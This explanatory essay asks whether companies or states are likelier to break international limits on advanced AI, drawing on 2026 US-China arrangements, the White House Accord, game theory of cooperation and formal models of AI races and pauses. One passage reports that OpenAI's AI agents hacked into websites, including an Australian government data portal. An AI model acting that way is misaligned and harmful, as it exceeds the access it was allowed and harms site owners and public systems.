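# Are companies racing for profit easier to restrain than states racing for security? Defection from international limits on AI

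## What counts as defection, and who can defect

International limits on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are agreed rules on how governments and companies may build or use the most capable AI systems. Proposals include pauses in development, caps on the computing power used to train a model, and requirements to test models before release. Any such limit would have to restrain both companies, which race for revenue, market share and investors' money, and states, which race because each fears that a rival will gain a military advantage. Knowing which of the two would be more likely to break a limit, and which would be easier to catch, punish or persuade, would help negotiators decide whom to write the rule for and where to put inspectors.

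In this debate, restraint means a limit on building or using advanced AI that an actor accepts or that others make it accept. Defection means breaking, evading or quitting an agreed limit while others keep it. A company that pauses training on its own initiative and later resumes has not defected, because it had no agreement with anyone. A state that drops a limit has not defected either if every other party is dropping it too. But a state that withdraws from a treaty with the required notice has defected, even though it broke no law, because its rivals are still bound.

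Conduct is profit-driven if its main motive is revenue, market share or investor returns, and security-driven if its main motive is fear of military inferiority or attack. Companies and governments can act from either motive. In the US cabinet, for instance, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has favoured selling American chips to China, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has taken a harder line, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

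### The builder and the signatory

Governments built the first nuclear weapons and would have signed any agreement to limit them, so there was little question of who could defect. With AI, private companies competing for first place lead development, but governments would sign the agreement. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) takes this contrast in who leads development from a 2023 essay by Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, and the political scientist Graham Allison. It also takes two others from the essay. Nuclear weapons are physical and need large facilities, whereas AI is digital, and nuclear weapons evolved over decades, whereas AI may have moved on before a slow negotiation ends. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at a US national laboratory, conclude that companies face different risks and rewards from states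 and may give national interests too little weight.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. One difference they regularly cite is that private industry dominates AI, whereas states controlled nuclear technology from early on. Hatz does not think this makes the comparison useless. If a policy worked for warheads but would fail for AI, the reason is worth knowing.

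Whether an AI developer is private is a matter of degree. Buchanan and Collins, writing in *Foreign Affairs*, describe the scaling-up of AI as essentially a private activity, unlike nuclear weapons, space travel or stealth aircraft, which came out of US government programmes or large public funding. They add that AI, too, has roots in government-funded science. Their description also fits the United States better than other countries. The China Focus essay *The Window Before the Workarounds* counts about two dozen frontier laboratories across the United States and China, and describes most of them as tied to the state. A company can own the computers while its government has considerable influence over what runs on them.

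A treaty binds the states that join it, and it reaches companies only through the law of a country that has power over them. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, requires each member state to prohibit people and firms under its jurisdiction from doing what the state itself has promised not to do. A company's conduct becomes a breach of the treaty when its government directed it or did too little to stop it.

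### Four cases

A company may defy its government by evading, for money, a limit that the state has accepted, written into law and wants kept. The closest case on record is the alleged smuggling of top-end AI chips, which The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* includes among the troubles surrounding the chip designer Nvidia. The rule there is a US export control that China never agreed to, but it is similar in that the government wants the limit to hold and sellers can earn more by evading it.

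A state may also defect by tolerating a breach by one of its companies. OpenAI, the US developer of ChatGPT, has acknowledged that its AI agents (programs that carry out tasks online by themselves) hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. If the US government had promised Australia that it would see that US companies kept such agents contained, and had then looked into the matter and done nothing, OpenAI's lapse would have become a defection by the United States, even though no official had ordered it.

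A government may also defect through its companies. A state that has promised to keep its armed forces out of some use of AI can leave the work to a contractor and buy the result later. Fujimoto and Benz list partnerships in which defence contractors and leading AI companies already develop military applications from the most capable models. These partnerships break no agreement, but they mean that a government that wanted to get round a future one would have little to set up.

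Finally, a government may run its own secret programme, with its own staff and computers. The model is the Manhattan Project, the wartime US effort that produced the first atomic bomb, although that was not a defection because there was no limit to break. Hatz reports the philosopher Toby Ord's conclusion that Soviet spying undermined the project's security, so the US kept the project secret from the public but not from its most important rival.

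When a company defies its government, the government still supports the limit, and better domestic enforcement can solve the problem. In the other cases, the state that ought to enforce the limit is breaking it or helping to break it, and any pressure has to come from abroad.

Outsiders may not be able to tell whether a company or its government is responsible for a breach. A forbidden training run in a commercial data centre looks much the same whether the company hid it from the government, the government knew and did nothing, or the government paid for it. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times, raised a similar worry about the OpenAI incidents. If American agents got into sensitive Chinese infrastructure, or Chinese agents into American, he thought it unclear how either government could assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. A government that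 mistakes a company's breach for a state's may retaliate against a state that was trying to keep its word.

### Five questions

Whether an actor will defect, and whether anyone can stop it, depends on five things.

1. How much does the actor gain by defecting? A company might gain customers by releasing a model before its rivals, and a state might gain a military lead. The size of the prize also depends on the rule, since skipping a safety test may save weeks, while secretly exceeding a cap on training may produce a model that no competitor can match.

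2. How much does it lose if it complies and a rival defects? This is separate from the gain, because an actor with no wish to lead may still cheat from fear of being left behind. Bessent was reasoning along these lines in November 2026 when he argued that US laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that, he said, attackers were using in cyberattacks.

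3. How likely is defection to be seen? Verification means checking, by inspection, measurement or intelligence, that the parties are keeping a limit. Fujimoto and Benz give a nuclear example. The Soviet SS-20 and SS-25 missiles looked alike from outside and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned only the SS-20, so experts developed equipment that told them apart by the neutrons their warheads gave off. The authors know of no comparable measurement that would reveal what an AI system is capable of doing.

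4. Who can punish the defector, and with what? A government can fine a company, withdraw its licence or prosecute its managers. Against a government there are only other governments, which can impose sanctions, retaliate in kind or abandon the limit themselves, and the last of these punishes everyone.

5. Can the actor weaken the rule itself? An actor that can shape a limit may never need to break it. Companies can lobby, or help to write the technical standards on which a rule relies. States can refuse to sign. The Soviet Union did so with the Baruch Plan, the US proposal of 1946 to put nuclear technology under an international authority, which on one account in Hatz's review it saw as a way to lock in American dominance.

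An actor with more to gain from defecting is not necessarily harder to restrain. A company might gain a great deal by defecting and still be easy to restrain, if its regulator would notice and could shut it down. A state with much less to gain might be nearly impossible to restrain if nobody could see what it was doing.

### The limits in force in December 2026

There is not yet much to defect from. The existing arrangements cover either American companies or the American and Chinese governments, and none links the two.

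On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump signed a one-page voluntary document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, together with executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. Jeff Bezos of Amazon and the heads of Microsoft and the chip maker AMD attended without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes the document's four layers of control. Each company should monitor the capabilities and behaviour of its models during training and after release. An internal team should check that the monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator should check it again. An independent committee of the board should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes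 any problems.

None of the four layers is a pause or a cap, so the accord restrains how a company races, but each company still decides how fast to go. Nothing enforces the accord either. Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* reprints a commentary by someone who used to negotiate binding agreements with companies at CFIUS, the US government committee that screens foreign investment for security risks. By law, such agreements must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. In the accord, the signatories "believe" that each company "should" adopt the controls, and the commentator complains that nobody could show that a company had broken a sentence like that. The accord uses "will" only where the companies undertake to meet regularly and set standards.

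The signatories left open the possibility that their measures might later become law or regulation, in which case the companies would have written the first draft of the rules that bind them. There is no government-appointed auditor and no common method of testing, so two companies could each pass their own audit and fail the other's. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

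Four days before the signing, at the end of President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the White House announced a dialogue with China on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for the two sides to contact each other about AI incidents. *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from China's state news agency Xinhua, confirmed both. China's commerce ministry said in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* that Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng lead the dialogue as part of their trade talks and had already held a first session. The next was due in November, on the 27th according to the Taiwanese news site UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

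The dialogue does not limit anyone, and it is hard to say what would count as misusing the incident channel because the governments have published so little about how to use it. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) pointed out that the White House fact sheet did not define an incident, and *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) found it equally unclear what each side would have to notify the other about. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, called for a shared definition of major risk, deadlines for reporting and consequences for a party that fails to report. On 24 November, in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri was still proposing developers' duties before release as a subject for future talks.

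Some of this thinness is deliberate. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". A more sympathetic case for modest commitments is "AI safety in parallel", which Sheehan (2026) proposes in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* and Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* takes up. Each country would test its models and adopt safeguards for its own reasons, and neither would make its own caution depend on the other's. Defection is then impossible, because nobody has promised anything. But a country that fears falling behind gets no assurance that its rival will slow down too, and that assurance is probably the whole point of limits that would slow a country down a lot.

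The closest thing to a shared limit came out of Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. No written statement after the talks mentioned the understanding, according to the US broadcaster VOA. Xi's own remarks were broader. He said the two countries should guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it always under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which took the remarks from Xinhua.

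At the same summit, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a written joint declaration reaffirming that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", according to Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026), but for AI there is only one American official's account of a conversation. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or who would monitor it, and that they have yet to settle which operations count as major. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions must stay with people, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendation. This would still comply with the letter of the understanding, because a human would be involved.

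Bessent also insisted that the agreement was unrelated to the competition between the two countries. On the day the presidents met, a new US rule restricting China's access to advanced AI chips took effect, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). Trump told reporters on 20 November that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but he did not say what they would be or when they would start. In early December, with a fourth meeting between the two presidents days away, their armed forces had still not finished a memorandum on preventing accidents, a much older and simpler subject. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) attributed the slow progress to differing views within the US administration.

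## Why security agreements are thought harder to keep than economic ones

The understanding on military AI that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen has no written text, and no one monitors it. But the two countries have traded under the written rules of the World Trade Organization for a quarter of a century, though they often quarrel over them. Lipson (1984), in *International Cooperation in Economic and Security Affairs*, tried to explain why states make so many more rules for commerce than for arms. The usual explanation for weak international rules is anarchy, the absence of any authority above states. Lipson thought it misleading to stress anarchy alone, because states cooperate extensively in economic affairs under the same condition.

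Lipson explained the difference by what happens to a state whose partner cheats. If a country keeps its tariffs low while a partner raises them, it loses some exports, notices the loss and can raise its own tariffs the next year. If it disarms while a rival secretly arms, it may lose a war before it can respond. Poor monitoring is therefore more dangerous in security than in trade, and a government will hesitate to sign an arms agreement unless it can see a good deal of what the other side is doing. Opponents of SALT II, the 1979 US-Soviet treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, stressed how hard it would be to monitor. Lipson allowed for exceptions in economic affairs, mainly over money. He thought the most notable was the US decision of 15 August 1971 to stop exchanging dollars for gold, which left foreign central banks holding dollars they could no longer convert.

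Lipson compared economic issues with security issues, and states are the parties to trade rules too. Whether a company is easier to restrain than a state also depends partly on who has power over the company.

### Temptation and fear

The standard model of the problem is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. In Oye's *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, each player most prefers to defect while the other cooperates, followed by joint cooperation, then joint defection, and finally cooperating while the other defects. If two states with these preferences agree to cap the size of their AI training runs, each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Both therefore defect and end up with their third choice when they could have had their second.

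Some rivalries have a different structure. In the game Oye calls Stag Hunt, each player prefers joint compliance to every other outcome, even cheating alone. A government that thought unrestrained AI dangerous to everyone might rank the outcomes this way. It would then cheat only if it suspected the other side was about to, and it would need reassurance more than threats. In Deadlock, at least one side prefers an open race to any mutual limit, so there is no agreement to enforce. Oye passes on the advice to suspect Deadlock first when states are in conflict, before asking why they missed a deal both wanted.

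*Cooperation under the security dilemma* (Jervis 1978) argues that players in a Prisoner's Dilemma are more likely to cooperate when cheating gains the cheat little and does its victim little harm, when joint compliance is worth a lot and joint defection is very harmful, and when each side expects the other to comply. Lipson quotes Jervis's ideal case, in which cheating by others would do a state little harm but a breakdown of cooperation would do it great harm in the long run. Lipson thinks such cases are more common in economic issues. This is a claim about frequency, so a given limit on AI might or might not fit the ideal case. A rival that skipped a safety test would probably do a country much less harm than one that secretly breached a training cap.

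In the security dilemma, one state's steps to make itself safer make others less safe, so they arm too. Jervis also argued that the dilemma eases when defending is easier than attacking, and when defensive weapons look different from offensive ones. These two variables give four worlds, and geography and technology determine which one states live in. A fortress protects its owner without threatening anyone. An AI model that finds flaws in software helps its owner to repair them and also to break into other people's systems, so a rival cannot tell from the model alone what its owner intends. If such models also help attackers more than defenders, AI belongs in the worst of the four worlds.

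### How long a cheat can go unnoticed

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, put the effect of monitoring into a formula. Suppose that a deal is worth z a year to a state. If the state cheats, it gets a larger amount, a, each year until the other side finds out and responds, which takes D years. From then on both sides defect for good, and the cheat loses c a year. The state discounts future gains at a rate r, so a low r means that it cares a lot about the future. It does better to keep the deal if

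r × D ≤ ln((a + c) / (a − z))

where ln is the natural logarithm. To take some made-up numbers, let z and c both be 0.5 and let r be 10% a year. If cheating pays 2 a year, the state will keep the deal as long as the other side would catch it within about five years. If cheating pays 10 a year, the other side has to catch it within one. A worse deal also makes the state harder to hold. If its share z falls to 0.2 and cheating pays 2, the five years shrink to a little over three.

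The formula supports Lipson's point about monitoring, since a larger gain from cheating leaves less time to catch it. But it omits the victim's loss, the other half of his argument. Each state in the model considers only whether it would gain by cheating if the other side kept its word. If neither would gain, neither cheats, and the victim's loss never occurs. That loss matters when a government is unsure how its rival calculates. If it sees a one-in-ten chance that the rival will cheat regardless, it has to weigh that chance of catastrophe against the benefits of the agreement, and it may stay out of an agreement that neither side would have broken.

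The formula also assumes that the victim can still retaliate, which could fail with AI. The response window is the time between the start of a rival's secret advance and the point at which that advance becomes decisive. If detection takes longer than this, the threat of retaliation cannot deter cheating, however much the cheat cares about the future.

### When the partner gains more

A state may refuse a deal even if it is sure that nobody will cheat. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, argued that states care about more than their absolute gains, meaning what they get from a deal whatever the others get. They also watch their relative gains, meaning what they get compared with what a rival gets, because a partner that grows faster may use its strength against them later. Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, discusses the formula in which Grieco expressed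 this. In simpler notation it is

U = V − k(W − V)

V is what the state gets from the deal, W is what its partner gets, and k measures how much the state minds the gap between them. U is the deal's value to the state after accounting for that gap. Grieco took k to be above zero even between allies.

If a deal brings state A a gain of 5 and state B a gain of 8, the gap is 3, and A values the deal at 5 − 3k, where k is the weight A gives to the gap. If k is 0, A considers only its own gain and accepts. If k is 1, the deal is still worth 2 to A. At k = 5/3 it is worth nothing, and above that A rejects a deal that would have made it richer. For B, the gap adds to the deal's value because it is in B's favour.

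Lieshout objects that Grieco ignores what happens without a deal. A state might hate that an ally will gain far more from an alliance than it will, and still join if the alternative is certain destruction by a common enemy. In the same example, suppose that without an agreement A and B would each lose 10. Because their losses are equal, having no deal is worth −10 to A at any value of k. A should then accept as long as 5 − 3k is above −10, which holds until k reaches 5 instead of 5/3. A government that believes an unrestrained AI race is dangerous can therefore accept a much more lopsided agreement than one that finds the race tolerable.

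The political scientist Duncan Snidal replied to Grieco that concern about relative gains generally weakens as the number of states grows. If A is one of ten equal states, making the deal with B leaves it 3 behind B but 5 ahead of the other eight. If A refuses, B may simply find another partner. Mosher (2003), in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, disputes this result, arguing that the analysis behind it makes two implicit and inaccurate assumptions. In Grieco, Powell and Snidal's exchange, *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (1993), Grieco complained that Snidal's assumptions let Snidal avoid the realist argument. Even if Snidal is right, his reply applies poorly to the United States and China, because the contest for the most capable AI is mostly between those two countries. It applies better to companies, because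 there are more of them at the frontier.

Robert Powell, another political scientist, argued that the gap matters only when a state can turn today's gain into force against its partner. If B would lose more from a war than it could win, B's extra 3 does not threaten A, and A can safely take its 5. On this view k depends on circumstances, and it rises when force becomes easier to use or more effective. Grieco found Powell's model constructive but thought it ignored other important reasons for caring about the gap.

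Fearon adds that the parties could also divide the gains differently. If B gave A 1.5, each would end up with 6.5. Relative gains block a deal only if the parties can neither arrange a division that preserves their relative strength nor credibly promise not to exploit a change in it. Such a division would be difficult to arrange for AI. A freeze on training, for example, would preserve the leader's advantage. In return, the follower might ask for chips or access to models, which the leader is likely to regard as the source of its strength.

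Companies have these worries too. In a winner-take-all market, customers flock to the best model, and its developer can then afford to buy more chips and hire its rivals' researchers. A company that gains 5 while its competitor gains 8 has reason to be alarmed, even if its owners want only profit. Powell's logic applies here, with buying power in place of force. But a company's failure does less harm than a country's defeat, because shareholders in a failed developer may own part of the winner and its engineers can go to work there, while the citizens of a defeated country have no similar way to spread their risk.

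States do not care only about relative gains, either. Fearon reexamined studies by Grieco and Michael Mastanduno that showed governments pressing hard for the better share in trade bargaining among the United States, Japan and the European Community. He found only slim evidence that they did so because they feared later military threats or economic extortion. Mastanduno himself wrote that the immediate concern was economic well-being, not military security. A government may simply want a larger share, as companies do when they bargain.

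### Who has power over a company

A government can fine, license and prosecute its companies, but nothing comparable exists between states. Lipson, quoted by Grieco, called the lack of reliable guarantees an essential feature of international relations, whereas within a country the government enforces contracts. A government can also end a Prisoner's Dilemma among its own companies by imposing the same limit on all of them, so that a company willing to slow down if its rivals did no longer has to trust them.

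Suppose a company would earn 100 million dollars by breaking a limit, and the regulator catches one breach in five. The company expects to pay a fifth of the fine, so the fine must exceed 500 million to make cheating unprofitable. If the regulator also confiscates the 100 million, a fine above 400 million is enough. If it catches only one breach in twenty and confiscates nothing, the fine must exceed 2 billion. The fine must also be larger when courts are slow. If the company in the original example discounts the future at 10% a year and expects to pay five years later, the fine must exceed about 805 million.

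Fines stop deterring companies when the possible gain is large enough. A company that stood to gain 10 billion dollars, with a one-in-five chance of being fined, would have to face a fine above 50 billion, and the threat would fail if the company did not have that much. A regulator can also imprison the managers, a penalty that does not depend on what the company owns, or close a data centre, which takes away the means of cheating. Sanctions against a state also hurt the countries that impose them, so the size of the penalty is limited by how much harm those countries will accept.

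This argument holds only if the home government wants to enforce the limit. The government sets the fine and also pays for the inspectors, whose work determines the chance of detection. It may come to regard a company's breach as a national advantage, especially if it suspects that the rival government is letting its own companies cheat. Without repealing anything, it could cut the inspectorate until inspectors catch only one breach in a hundred. If a 500 million fine had been just enough to deter a breach before the cuts, the fine would now have to be 10 billion. Under the White House Accord the fine is zero, so no amount of auditing would deter a company through the threat of a fine.

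A company is therefore about as easy to restrain as its government wants it to be. When the government fears a foreign rival, Lipson's problem returns between the two states, because the company's compliance then depends on its government's confidence in the other state. But a state that wants to keep an agreement can make its companies comply, which removes one way the agreement could fail.

### Deals that are easy to keep and hard to strike

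Lipson's contrast between economic and security affairs is also open to a broader objection. Fearon thinks it is a mistake to treat different issues as different games. In his view, whether the subject is arms, trade or the environment, states must first bargain over which of many possible agreements to adopt and then enforce the one they chose. He accepts that these two stages can differ between issues, so Lipson's contrast can still hold as a difference in how strongly states are tempted to defect and how quickly others detect it.

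In Fearon's model, a long future makes an agreement easier to enforce, because a cheat has more to lose, but harder to reach, because each side will live with the terms for longer and so has more reason to hold out for better ones. In one of his examples, the better of two deals is worth 20% more than the worse one, and both leaders discount the future at 10% a year. In the slowest outcome the model allows, they settle within a year about 63% of the time, and the average wait is a year. If they discount the future at only 5%, the average wait doubles. This result may not hold for all bargaining, because Fearon's two sides can choose only between two deals, and models in which they can propose any compromise give conflicting answers.

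Fearon argues that governments bargain harder when they expect an agreement to bind them, and trade talks support this to some extent. Governments concluded the Kennedy Round of tariff negotiations in May 1967, only when the US president's authority to negotiate was about to expire. In the Uruguay Round, they let deadlines set by Congress pass while the United States and the European Community each waited for the other to give way on farm subsidies. Economic agreements may therefore be hard to reach, even if they are easier to keep than security agreements.

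Fearon interprets the early Cold War the same way. Soviet and American leaders both expected to face each other for decades, which should have helped them enforce a deal, yet they kept racing. John Foster Dulles, the US secretary of state, wrote in June 1955 that the Soviet bloc could not match American military output indefinitely and that the United States should not give up its bargaining power for little in return. He was waiting for the Soviet bloc to tire first. A government that expects its lead in AI to grow has the same reason to put off an agreement.

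A company may be in the opposite position. If it could run out of money within two years, a penalty in the fifth year will not deter it much. But it has less reason to hold out for perfect terms, and it might quickly accept a mediocre rule that also bound its competitors. How hard a company is to restrain would then depend on how long it expects to last, which differs a good deal between a start-up and a large company with other businesses.

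Enforcement can affect bargaining even when nobody mentions it, because states that expect cheating to go undetected have no reason to bargain seriously. They may discuss monitoring, sign something vague or not talk at all. In the 1950s the Soviet Union refused inspections on its territory because it thought they were a cover for spying. Serious bargaining came in the early 1960s, over a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, which each side could detect from outside. Satellites later made it possible to count missiles without sending anyone in. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman have since built a general theory of arms control on the conflict between the openness that monitoring requires and the secrecy that states want for their security.

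States rarely negotiate agreements they expect to be unenforceable, so the agreements they do negotiate are a biased sample. Fearon warns that this makes bargaining look like the main obstacle in the cases scholars study. Either enforcement or bargaining could explain why the US-China arrangements on AI are vague. The two governments may doubt that they could catch each other cheating, or they may each be waiting for better terms. Inspectors would help only with the first problem.

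## What mathematical models of AI races show

Fearon's formula shows when two parties will keep an agreement they have already made. Models of AI races show when competitors would slow down at all, and they add the risk that one competitor causes a disaster for everyone. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) traces this work back to *Racing to the Precipice*, which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published in 2016. In that model, each team gives up some safety to gain speed, and the winner's precautions determine how likely a disaster is. Teams take fewer precautions when coming first is worth more. Less obviously, they also take fewer when they know more about their rivals' progress.

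### Two companies and a shared disaster

Teams in the 2016 model choose once, whereas the two profit-maximizing companies in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) can change speed at any moment while watching each other's progress. Speed runs from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and a company's capability is its speed added up over time. A safety threshold, representing the capability that safety research and institutions can cope with, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger as long as the more capable company stays at or below the threshold. Once that company is above it, a disaster can strike at any moment, at a rate (the hazard) that never falls as the company moves further above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both companies' profits.

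Until then, a company with capability A whose rival has capability B earns a profit of

exp(αA − βB)

Here α is the rate at which a company's own progress raises its profit, and β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it. In the model, α is larger than β, so both companies earn more if they advance equally. If β is close to zero, the companies sell into almost separate markets. If β is close to α, a company loses most of what it gains by advancing when its rival advances equally.

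Suppose the companies start level with each other and with the threshold. If both race, their profits grow at a rate of α − β, but they run the risk of disaster. If both advance at speed g, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, profits grow at only g(α − β) and there is no risk. Joint pacing therefore pays at least as much as joint racing when

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

where λ is the effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make racing worth as much as it is worth under the actual, changing one.

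Suppose, using invented numbers rather than the paper's, that g is 0.5 and α is 0.10 a year. If β is 0.02, the companies benefit from pacing together once the hazard reaches 0.04, or roughly a 4% chance of disaster a year. If β is 0.08, a hazard of 0.01 is enough. The more the contest depends on relative position, the less the companies lose by slowing down together, because each avoids most of the harm that the other's progress would have done to it. The relative gains that worried Grieco do not arise here, since the companies are level both before and after they slow down.

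When progress is visible, the same cutoff also determines whether a company would be tempted to break away from pacing. A company that breaks away and races forever earns at least as much as it would from joint racing, because its rival can never get ahead of it. If the rival starts racing as soon as it notices, the company earns no more than that. Pacing can then last whenever it is more profitable than joint racing.

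But racing can last too. A company that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up growth at the full rate of (1 − g)α, because its rival's progress goes on hurting it. This gives three regions:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the companies race, and permanent joint pacing cannot be an equilibrium.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria, and each company does what it expects the other to do.
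- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and all-out racing is not, because even a company facing a determined racer gains by holding back for a while.

The upper cutoff does not depend on β. In the invented example it is 0.05 in both cases, so mutual restraint and a race are both possible between 0.04 and 0.05 when β is 0.02, and between 0.01 and 0.05 when β is 0.08. A more relative contest makes mutual restraint possible at a lower risk, but does not lower the risk needed to rule out a race. Two such companies would usually be in something like Oye's Stag Hunt, where each needs to be convinced that the other will slow down.

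Starting late also makes restraint harder. If capability is already far above the threshold, the leader keeps racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would slow its growth and leave it exposed to the hazard in the meantime. The companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model count only their own lost profits. Companies that also cared about the harm to everyone else would slow down more readily.

### What a hidden lead does

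AI companies usually have internal models that outsiders have not seen. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a lag, L, before a rival can observe a company's progress. A company that secretly races builds a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival can respond, and the rival never closes it. Pacing fails below the lower cutoff however short the lag is, and survives above the upper cutoff however long it is. Between the two cutoffs, pacing survives only if the lag is short enough.

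In the invented example, suppose β is 0.08, as in the more relative contest, and the companies discount the future at 10% a year. If the hazard is a constant 2% a year, they can keep pacing as long as each sees the other's progress within about three years. If it is 1.2%, they must see it within about seven months. Slowing down together would benefit both companies at any hazard above 1%, but at 1.2%, two companies that could each hide their progress for a year would race anyway, and both would be worse off.

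Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the lag. In the 2016 model, knowing more about rivals makes the race more dangerous, but the teams in that model cannot respond to what they learn after they have chosen, while these companies can. An inspection scheme would probably help more where the parties can still change course.

### How much of the company race is about the prize

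Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a race among three companies. The race covers a "takeoff period", which begins with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The starting figures come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, racing companies put half their computing power into making models more capable, finish in 18 months and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. A common rule, or one limit that binds every competitor, would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the risk to 6% if it were set to maximize the companies' joint payoff.

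The rule that achieves this is extreme, allowing companies to spend only 0.06% of their computing power on capability research. Milder cuts do little because computing power doubles every six months in the model. Halving the research share, for example, delays the end by only about four months. If the rule could delay the end by no more than a year, the lowest achievable risk would be 47%.

Two forces make the companies race. One is the hazard externality, the part of the danger created by one racer's speed that falls on others and that it therefore ignores. With three companies, each bears a third of the hazard it adds. The other is the contest for a commercial prize, which a company is more likely to win if it arrives early. Gan combines them in a hurdle, the amount by which one more month of delay must reduce the total hazard before a company will accept it:

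hurdle = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

In this example, there are three companies (N = 3) and the monthly discount rate (r) is 0.25%. The prize is half of what the companies stand to gain (π = 0.5), and the link between arriving early and winning has a strength (κ) of 0.075. The hurdle is then about 8.3% a month, and 7.5 percentage points of it come from the contest. Under the common rule the hurdle is only r, 0.25%, because some company wins the prize at any speed and the group counts the whole hazard.

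How much of the extra risk the contest explains depends on which force Gan removes first.

| | Racing carries a 75% risk | Racing carries a 25% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Risk under a common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Contest's share of the gap, removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Contest's share, removed after the hazard externality | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two orders | 65% | 44% |

The order matters because each force magnifies the other. A company that ignores two thirds of the hazard it creates acts as if every benefit of speed, including a better chance at the prize, were three times as large. At the lower risk, the ignored hazard accounts for more of the gap on average than the contest does. Removing the profit motive for coming first would therefore leave much of the problem in place, because other people would still bear part of the losses from the companies' risks.

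These percentages depend on the model's assumptions and are not measurements. Gan chose κ so that racing companies would spend half of their computing power on research, as in the scenario, which builds a strong contest into the model. The size of the prize is also assumed. If the risk of catastrophe under racing is below about 12%, no value of κ produces the assumed race. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher put the risk at 5 to 10%, although they were not asked about a takeoff at full speed. The paper is a single-author preprint, and Gan discloses using Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the simulation code.

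A rule for all companies reduces the risk about four times as much as a rule for one. If one company alone cuts its research to 0.06%, its rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. Competition also speeds up as companies join, with two finishing in about 28 months and four or five in under 15.

In this model, more safety work does not replace a limit on speed. If every company raised the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, racing companies would put all the rest into research, and the risk would still be 54%. With the same share for safety and a common limit on speed, the risk would be 4%. The White House Accord does not limit speed, so it does not slow the race in the model.

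Gan finds that companies would also slow to the pace of the common rule if each published every capability finding immediately. None could then get ahead, and each would bear the whole hazard its research added. But in practice companies publish late and leave things out, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

### The shrinking response window

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that agree to pause AI development. It is meant to test proposals such as the AI Futures Project's Plan A, in which the United States and China would halt development for five years. In the model, the follower starts six months behind the leader. If the leader alone stopped, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, because about four fifths of its initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and it gains less from them as the gap closes.

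In Gan's model, the gap between the two countries' AI models stays the same during a mutual pause, but both countries keep adding computing power, so a secret programme that starts later runs faster. The follower would need 12 months to catch up if it cheated on the first day, 8.6 months if it cheated after a year and 5.7 months if it cheated after two. The leader has that long to respond. Fearon's formula requires the other side to detect cheating within a certain time. In Gan's model the time available shrinks as the pause goes on, even though an observer comparing the two countries' AI models would see no change.

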